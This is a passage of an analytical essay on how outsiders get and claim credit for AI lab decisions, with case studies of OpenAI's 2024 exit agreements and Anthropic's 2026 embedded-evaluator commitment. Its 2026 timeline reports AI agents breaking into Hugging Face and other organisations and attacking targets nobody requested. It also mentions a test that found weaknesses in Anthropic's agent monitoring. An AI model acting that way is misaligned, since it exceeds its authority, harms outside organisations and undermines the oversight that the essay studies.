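Grantmaking also encourages overstated claims of impact. A nonprofit applying for a grant has to say what it achieved, and admitting that the lab would probably have made the same decision anyway weakens its application. The funder's staff look better if the grants they recommended worked, and they learn about the results largely from the nonprofit. Neither side has much reason to look for other explanations of the lab's decision.

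Career programmes count placements because they are easy to count. Suppose 100 people take safety jobs at labs in one year. Sixty of them did a fellowship, 80 spoke to a careers adviser, and 50 took an online course. The three programmes can truthfully report 190 placements between them, and a funder that supported all three may count all 190. If 70 of the 100 would have found such a job anyway, the programmes together made a difference to 30. If the labs would have filled those 30 posts with other people, the gain is only the difference between the 30 hires and the people they replaced.

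A placement is also, at most, evidence of access. Someone hired for a safety team may have no say over releases, or may move to work that makes models more capable. Critics of the labs count the same placements as harmful because the hires gave the companies talented staff.

Three retrospectives from 2026 differ a lot in how they handle these problems. One is a reply by a defender of effective altruism to a sceptic, in the discussion of the former journalist's essay. It credits the movement with better-staffed government AI institutes, outside evaluators such as METR, training programmes, and policy advocacy. The writer says that some of this would have happened anyway and some would not, but doesn't say which. He adds that having it earlier is still better. He thinks every example invites difficult questions, but that the movement's influence is clear when the examples are viewed together.

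Zooming out can be a sound argument when the doubts about each claimed success are independent. With ten claimed successes, each with a 20% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real would then be 89%. But the doubts are often shared. Growing public alarm after ChatGPT's release, for example, could explain new government institutes, new money for evaluators and new recruits to training programmes. Shared doubts like this keep the chance that at least one success is real much closer to 20%. The list also counts some things twice, since a person who leaves a training programme for an evaluator appears under both headings. Another participant complained that the items were intermediate steps, while the sceptic had asked about final results. The defender answered that AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

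Another contributor to the discussion measured the benefit in money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He estimated the pledges at about $37.8 billion, almost ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever paid out. He called it "at least plausible" that contact with the movement led the co-founders to take AI seriously enough to start the company, and crediting the movement with the money depends on this being true. If charities later report what they did with the money, the same benefit will be counted again.

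Karnofsky's February 2026 account of Anthropic's RSP is the best of the three, because he says what he thinks would have been worse without the policy. But he doesn't divide the credit, so METR, its advisers and Anthropic could each claim the same safeguards in their own impact reports.

### Blame as a claim of influence

The same standards apply to people who blame the community for the AI race. A 2025 essay on an effective altruism forum calls the researchers who founded Anthropic "moderate accelerationists", meaning that they sped up AI while believing they were making it safer. Its author admits the essay is not balanced and asks readers with inside knowledge to correct it.

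Most of the causal argument concerns the Anthropic founders' earlier years at OpenAI, and it relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Dario Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues wanted to grow more gradually. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used. According to the essay, publishing these laws drew competitors towards scaling.

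To answer the objection that somebody else would have done what OpenAI did, the author looks at the other candidates. Google's head of AI research asked his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them. Meta's leaders weren't interested. Chinese companies treated large language models as one research topic among many. The author guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

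Some of this evidence is better than what usually supports claims of good influence. The comparison with other companies directly addresses what would have happened otherwise. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough that people could discuss human values with it and give it feedback. He said this before there was a race he could be blamed for, so it is good evidence that a safety project was one of his reasons for scaling. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI's safety team to DeepMind in 2019, circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models. An investigator could ask for that memo and for DeepMind's budgets before and after it.

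The case is weaker on three points. First, other people at OpenAI besides Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be huge. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, Greg Brockman wanted publicity for the company, and Sam Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project possible. Second, the essay admits in its introduction that it makes the safety researchers look like the only developers. Third, OpenAI might have trained a smaller GPT-3 without Amodei, or trained it a year later, and the essay doesn't estimate either.

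Amodei and his colleagues were employees, so the community is responsible for their actions only to the extent that its ideas, money or approval put them in those jobs or changed what they did. The essay gives evidence of this influence, including Amodei's safety project and a $30 million grant to OpenAI that Karnofsky advised on, but much more of it is about what the researchers did afterwards.

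The author also counts actions that sped AI up without subtracting those that slowed it down, although the essay mentions some. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2's code by about nine months. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If it had released Claude that summer, the public excitement that followed ChatGPT might have started several months earlier.

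Most of the replies disputed other things. One commenter agreed that releasing GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI without any direct safety benefit, but thought it was better for such models to come out sooner and for companies that worry about risk to be in the lead. That is a disagreement about whether the effect was good, and it does not challenge the causal claim. Another commenter would have preferred a few well-supported accusations to a long list that spread distrust.

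Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, wrote that without him and the other investor from the community, the founders would certainly have raised as much money, perhaps on better terms. He believed they chose investors like him to keep venture capital's profit motive from playing a big part in their early strategy. He thought having such investors might also have helped with recruitment, but he wasn't sure. Because this account clears Tallinn of blame, it needs support from evidence about the offers Anthropic turned down. But he does at least consider what would have happened without the community's money, which moves the question from how much the community provided to what difference it made that the money came from investors like him.

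The essay's evidence should persuade a careful reader that there was a contribution, but not that it made a difference of "at least a few years." The same would be true if a nonprofit used this evidence to claim it had brought a safety practice forward by that much. The essay gives no calculation for the figure, and the estimates in the RLHF dispute, though for a narrower contribution, ranged from days to months.

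The essay also understates the delay before other labs released their own policies, a common mistake in favourable accounts. It says that Anthropic's lobbying for RSPs succeeded, citing the policies that OpenAI and DeepMind "soon" released. Amodei likewise understated DeepMind's eight-month delay when he told the story as a success.

### Influence that nobody claims

Some groups have reasons to understate their influence. The defender who listed effective altruism's achievements also wrote that the movement's brand is toxic in many places, so it is sometimes best if people don't trace a success back to it. He added that many of the examples are hard to discuss on a public forum. An adviser who privately persuaded a lab may also lose her access if she says so.

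Labs can leave outsiders out too. Anthropic credited ARC Evals when it published its RSP in 2023. In a 2024 letter to California legislators about SB 1047, an AI safety bill, it described a substantial effort by its leaders, including its chief executive, to draft and refine the policy, which it called the first in the industry. That passage doesn't mention ARC Evals. Everything in it may be true, but Anthropic was arguing that even experienced developers found such rules hard to write, and crediting outsiders would not have helped that argument.

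Understatement and overstatement don't cancel out. In the example with 40 proposals, suppose this time that the outsiders did cause the ten adoptions, and that four of them keep quiet about it. The public record then shows six successes and no failures, which understates the number of successes but still gives a success rate of 100%.

### Remedies and their limits

A group can list its own requests in advance, with a deadline and a baseline chance for each, as outsiders can for the AI Safety Index's recommendations. If a request is too sensitive to publish, the group can leave a dated copy with someone outside it. The list has to include requests that the group later drops, and someone has to maintain it after the person who started it leaves.

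Even a perfect list can reveal only large effects. If a group makes 40 proposals and labs would adopt each one anyway with a 25% chance, about ten adoptions will happen without any influence, typically give or take two or three by chance. Twelve adoptions would therefore be weak evidence of influence. The group would need about 16 to make luck an unlikely explanation, assuming labs decide on each proposal independently.

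Each participant divides 100% of the credit among all contributors, including the lab's own staff, its customers and the law. In the experiments, this kind of exercise reduced overclaiming, and not only because people noticed that their numbers had to add up. Some of the MBA students only listed the names of their group members before rating themselves, without giving anyone else a percentage, and they also claimed less. Other research found that it helps to think of collaborators as individuals, so a form should name people and organisations instead of grouping them as "others".

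People still overclaim after the exercise. In six-author groups, claims totaled 220% after the authors considered their co-authors, down from 261%. Shares that add up to 100% can also be wrong, and requiring that total suits Shapley values better than removal counterfactuals, which can correctly add up to more. *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) found that people who had contributed a lot were less satisfied, and less interested in working together again, after they considered what the others had done. A nonprofit that did most of the work may therefore refuse to repeat the exercise.

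**Review by a hostile reader.** Writers are poor judges of their own bias. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung et al., 2021) repeated two well-known experiments with 969 participants and again found that people consider themselves less prone to bias than others. A reviewer who wants the claim to be false will look harder than the writer for rival explanations. That reviewer could be a critic of the labs or a sceptic about AI risk for a report on good influence, or an Anthropic employee for an essay like the one on Anthropic.

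The reader should come from outside the community if possible, because people within it share assumptions. Several experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes. Hostile readers are biased too, and they tend to correct what is easy to check. Readers of the essay on Anthropic got its author to correct the number of trustees who oversee the company, to add that a careers website lists only safety-related jobs at the company, and to acknowledge that the company's staff had spoken to senators about a proposed ban on state AI laws. The author did not change the guess of a few years.

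A nonprofit can ask the lab to confirm a claim before publishing it. The lab's answer can be doubted for the same reasons as an interview, and Anthropic's two accounts of its RSP show that it can depend on the audience. The nonprofit should word the claim so that someone who took part in the decision could deny it, such as "Without our report, you would have released the model in June." If the lab refuses to answer, the nonprofit can publish the claim and report the refusal.

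## All the evidence applied to two decisions

In May 2024 OpenAI released most of its former employees from promises not to criticise the company, six days after a journalist made those promises public. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Influence is fairly easy to show in the first case. It is harder to show in the second, because although outsiders had asked for something very similar well beforehand, several other causes were pushing Anthropic the same way.

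### OpenAI's exit agreements

On Friday 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Willison (2024) copied out the main passages the same day. The agreement also forbade them to tell anyone it existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

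Sam Altman answered on the Saturday in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". He added that his team had already spent about a month fixing the exit paperwork, and that worried former employees could contact him.

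Piper then published a second report with some of the documents, including papers with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company was releasing a majority of them from their non-disparagement promises.

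If the report caused the release, OpenAI can't have decided on it before 17 May. The only public evidence that it might have is Altman's remark about the paperwork. He had a motive for making that remark, because it made the change look like the company's own idea. The remark was also about a different decision, since a company can rewrite the form that future leavers sign without releasing anyone who signed the old one. If OpenAI had already planned a general release, Altman would have had good reason to announce it on the Saturday, at the height of the criticism. Instead he offered to deal with former employees one at a time, and five days later the company was writing to them itself.

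### Why six days is strong evidence

A short gap between the report and the decision is strong evidence of influence only if the decision was unlikely to fall in that week anyway. Suppose OpenAI was certain to release its former staff within the next two years for its own reasons, and was equally likely to do so in any week. The chance of a release in the week after the report is then 1 in 104. If the report was the cause, the chance of a release within a week might be 30%. The likelihood ratio is about 31, or 15 decibels, in favor of the report being the cause.

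But that week was unusual. Getahun notes in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that the report followed the high-profile departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The departures may have prompted both journalists and managers to look at the exit terms. If the departures alone gave a 5% chance of a release that week, the ratio falls to 6, or a little under 8 decibels.

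An investigator who started at 30% would reach 72% with this ratio. If the change from individual offers to a general release was four times as likely under pressure from the report as under an existing plan, adding that evidence would bring her to 91%. These inputs are guesses, but a sceptic who rejects the result would have to identify which of them is badly wrong.

The complaint was also specific: former staff should keep their equity and be free to criticise the company. OpenAI granted the first demand in full and the second in large part, releasing people from one-sided agreements but not from those in which the company had made the same promise in return. A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout* suspected that prominent safety researchers had never received OpenAI's message releasing former staff. This is hard to check because, as *OpenAI Fallout* explains, anyone still bound by the agreement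 couldn't say so. The match between the complaint and OpenAI's message was therefore close but incomplete, whereas a vague complaint about how OpenAI treated its former staff could have matched almost any change.

The reversal also meant that OpenAI gave up its means of keeping former staff quiet in the same week that two of its best-known researchers left, and its chief executive had to apologise in public. A company following its commercial interest would keep such a clause for as long as nobody knew about it, but would have less reason to keep it once people knew. Many OpenAI employees expected to receive most of their pay as equity, and people inside the company described a firestorm after the report.

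Anger among the staff is better evidence for the claim than against it, because the report is the most likely reason current employees found out about the clauses. The secrecy clause had kept former employees from warning them. Legal advice is a more serious rival explanation, since OpenAI's lawyers may have doubted that the clauses would hold up in court. But they could have reached that view at any time, and the report explains why the company acted on it that week.

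The evidence conflicts on whether Altman knew about the clause. He signed the equity papers but said he was unaware of it, and chief executives do sign many things they haven't read closely. The report either informed him or embarrassed him into acting, and in both cases OpenAI changed course because of it. The conflict therefore affects only the explanation of how the report influenced OpenAI. It should also make an investigator more careful with Altman's remark about the month of work on the paperwork, which rests on the same post as his statement about the clause.

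### Who gets the credit

Piper worked for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, and wrote that she had seen the agreement. Someone with a copy must have shown it to her, probably at some risk, and a map of who has written papers together would not reveal that connection. The leakers were probably harder to replace than Piper, because they could have gone to another publication, perhaps a few weeks later, but no journalist could have published the agreement unless someone was willing to share it.

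Without Piper and her sources, OpenAI would plausibly have given employees who left later that summer a milder exit agreement, while people who had already left would have stayed bound until another leak or a lawsuit. The missing document is the draft paperwork from April 2024. If it already contained a release for past employees, Piper and her sources only made the release happen sooner, perhaps by weeks. A list of who received the 23 May message would show how large the change was.

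### Earlier proposals for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent examiner who works inside a lab, usually in its offices, with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and documents. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access of this kind (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The team would check whether the company was keeping to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models.

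The general idea of resident inspectors is decades old. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites them in proposing full-time auditors for high-risk AI organisations. By mid-February 2026 the comparison was so familiar that *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a forum essay, begins by calling it powerful but somewhat misleading. The essay puts more weight on continuous attention and rights to information than on where the inspectors sit. Nobody needed to persuade Anthropic that resident inspectors were possible, so the existence of such proposals barely changes the odds that outside influence changed its decision.

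A narrower version, in which a lab agrees to give staff of an independent organisation access like an employee's without a law requiring it, is more useful to an investigator. People around METR were suggesting parts of this in 2024. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a forum post from May of that year, someone who had evidently worked on METR's tests proposed that whenever at least ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. The commenter thought labs might agree to this.

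In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR's staff asked people not to say that METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude. The staff had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what they found, and lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs.

A later forum exchange, evidently from after Anthropic revised its scaling policy in October 2024, is the closest thing to an early proposal. An Anthropic employee wrote that a third-party audit felt like "a fabricated option", because no organisation was able to do one. A METR representative replied that the labs' willingness to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity, and listed "having an embedded METR employee observing the lab's processes" among the things that would take METR less work. The exchange is helpful because it records one lab employee's doubts before the decision, though the company's leaders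 may have felt differently.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a full scheme with four levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and see more for themselves. The scheme includes embedded auditors with employee-like access. Three of the paper's 48 authors worked at METR, although, according to the paper, not every author endorsed every claim.

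METR and Anthropic tried the idea two months later. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. So by September, Anthropic had already hosted a small version of what it was promising.

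Leicht's *Send Them In* called for people from a third-party organisation to sit in a lab's cafeteria, read its internal chat and ask its executives for interviews. It was online by 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. That gap is shorter than the one in the OpenAI case, but it is almost no evidence of influence, because Anthropic had run its pilot in March and Amodei is unlikely to have settled a commitment of this kind in two days.

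### The pressures of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's revised scaling policy introduces Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
| March | A METR employee tests Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks |
| June | Amodei calls for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; Anthropic discloses that Claude models broke into three organisations; more than 1,100 AI company employees sign an open letter |
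| 26 August | METR reports on six days of investigation at OpenAI |
| Early September | Anthropic discloses a further break-in; one of its researchers resigns with a public warning |
| 12 September | Amodei makes the commitment, and Altman follows |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that six METR employees are working inside the company |

Amodei himself supports the rival explanation that the summer's break-ins led to the commitment. He gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI systems have begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He writes that every lab should behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. The incident explains very well why the commitment came in September, but the idea can't have come from it, because the January paper and the March pilot both came first.

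The incident may also have influenced the decision partly through outsiders. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers of their report could see how arranging access before the next incident would help investigators.

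The July letter is a different kind of rival explanation, because its signatories worked at the labs. They didn't need an outside essayist to tell them what was happening there, and managers who fear losing staff have good reason to listen to them. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, in the week of Amodei's essay, added to the same pressure. But the total of 1,100 signatories is little evidence about Anthropic in particular, so an investigator would want to know how many of them worked there and whether its leaders discussed outside evaluators with them before September. Surely some signatories got their concerns from the AI safety community and others joined it because they were already concerned, which is the homophily problem again.

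Anthropic's policy of February 2026 looks like evidence that the company was moving towards outside scrutiny on its own. The access it gave METR had been growing for a year. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR had a person on Anthropic's premises. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and expected the company to change the public version in response. The September commitment continues this trend.

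Whether the trend counts against outside influence depends on who proposed each extension. If METR asked for them and Anthropic gave way, the trend reflects METR's influence. If Anthropic offered them, METR was agreeing to what the company had already decided. The published dates don't show which happened, because they would be the same in both cases.

Political pressure pushed in this direction too. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* mentions that a growing number of American lawmakers wanted new rules. Illinois had already passed a law, SB 315, under which, as Charnock and colleagues note, large developers must pay for an independent audit every year. Some kind of outside audit was therefore likely anyway, but no law required Anthropic to give the auditors desks. Amodei had also added to the political pressure himself. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's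 new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June he asked for government-backed testing, with an agency that could block dangerous models the way aviation authorities ground unsafe aircraft.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "this is a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's essay, though he chose to take Amodei at his word. A share sale gives a company reason to look trustworthy, but also to keep bad news from being published. If the sale drove the decision, we would expect a reassuring promise with tight control over what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic first sought an arrangement close to this, but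 the one it accepted was fairly different.

Any one of these pressures might have been enough for Anthropic to announce more outside scrutiny in the autumn of 2026, but they explain much less well why it chose this form of scrutiny.

### What Amodei's words and METR's ties add

Amodei names METR as an example of a suitable evaluator but doesn't credit METR or anyone else with the idea, whereas in 2023 the company credited ARC Evals at length. The only precedent he mentions is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

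The banking comparison is weak evidence. Some of the outside proposals looked to nuclear power, so Amodei may have reached the idea by another route. He may equally have read about banks in outside work, since Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Werbach and Conti-Brown, a historian of bank supervision, among those that look to industries with on-site reviews. Brundage and colleagues used the phrase "employee-like access" in January, so Amodei's use of it is good evidence that their proposal, or something descended from it, had reached him. But borrowed wording doesn't show that the proposal changed his mind.

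His mention of METR is weaker evidence than it appears. He would have named METR with a probability of perhaps 0.8 if its work had led to the commitment, and perhaps 0.5 if it had made no difference, since it was the best-known organisation of its kind. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.6, or about 2 decibels.

METR has extensive ties to Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that it accepts access and computing credits. METR could clearly reach Anthropic's decision-makers through these ties, but it could also have learned what Anthropic was willing to grant and then proposed that. This makes it hard to tell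 which way ideas travelled, as Karnofsky's position did in 2023.

### Why OpenAI followed

Altman's reply to Amodei is the best single piece of evidence in the second case, although it concerns OpenAI. Prothom Alo reports that Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He was publicly crediting his main competitor with the specific measure he promised to copy. Amodei has no legal or ownership power over OpenAI, so this counts as informal outside influence, though not by the AI safety community.

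Altman also said that pacing, meaning the speed of development, had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He didn't say that OpenAI had been planning to embed evaluators. But METR and Redwood had already worked on OpenAI's premises that summer, so OpenAI might have made a similar promise some months later without Amodei's essay. The essay most clearly changed the date and wording of the promise.

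Amodei's theory is that such copying happens through recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His account supports the strategy on which he founded Anthropic, so it needs checking against what the other companies remember. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care. But Altman replied too soon for the recruits to have played a part. A simpler explanation for his reply is that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and a refusal would have looked bad.

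### What had happened by December 2026

Anthropic's first announced partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. In September Anthropic said that Faculty would evaluate its models and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. The same day, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the labs and to take no payment that depends on their findings.

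In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. On Wednesday 14 October, METR proposed conditions: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and about redactions. On Thursday, Anthropic announced terms that at least partly met these conditions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could require narrowly defined redactions but couldn't veto METR's findings, and METR could publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered.

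The one-day gap between METR's request on Wednesday and the result on Thursday is weak evidence of influence, because the two sides had been negotiating for weeks and METR probably published what it already expected to get. Anthropic's earlier movement is much stronger evidence. The company began by seeking significant control over publication and ended without a veto, and a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that it had recently become more open. An investigator can compare the lab's first position with METR's request and the outcome, and see that the lab moved toward the request.

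However, METR had leverage because it could refuse to take part, which would have left Anthropic to keep a very public promise without the evaluator its chief executive had named. The Reuters story may also have helped, since a company that has just promised openness doesn't want press reports that it is asking for a right to censor.

METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other partners get less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has a narrow brief in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval before it publishes anything. In December, Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with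 reality", because neither lab was giving the full employee-like access it had promised.

By then Amodei was asking for a law to require embedded evaluators across the industry. If legislators pass one, labs that adopt embedded evaluators afterward will be complying with the law, so their decisions won't be evidence of how persuasive METR was.

### Grading the two cases

The two claims to test are that Piper's report caused OpenAI to release its former staff in May 2024, and that outside proposals caused Anthropic to commit to embedded evaluators in September 2026.

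| Test | OpenAI's exit agreements | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Altman apologised for the clause the day after the report | Amodei named METR and used a phrase from the January proposal |
| Hoop | Passed, unless an April draft already released past employees | Passed; proposals and a pilot came before the commitment |
| Smoking gun | Nearly: individual offers became a general release within five days, matching the complaint | None in public; Amodei gives other reasons and credits nobody with the idea |
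| Doubly decisive | No single item, but the evidence together comes close | No |
| Verdict | Very probably caused the release | Probably shaped the form; little sign that it caused the commitment |

For OpenAI, the dates, the match between complaint and outcome, and the likely counterfactual all point to outside influence. The only testimony against it comes from the person with the most to gain from denying it. For Anthropic, the dates and ties also point to outside influence, but Amodei attributes the decision to the incidents and the speed of AI progress. Both explanations could be right if the incidents determined when Anthropic acted and METR's earlier work determined what it did. That reading fits the public evidence best, but an investigator should distrust such a tidy compromise until a document supports it.

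The correspondence that set up the March pilot and Amodei's drafts would both help. If METR pressed for the pilot and Anthropic hesitated, as its employee had in the earlier forum exchange, the case for outside influence becomes strong. If Anthropic approached METR, most of the credit belongs to Anthropic. A June draft that already contained the embedded evaluators would rule out the July break-ins, the employees' letter and the resignation as origins of the commitment. If the evaluators first appear in late August, after METR had reported from inside OpenAI, the incident becomes the main cause, with METR's investigation as one of the ways it reached Amodei.
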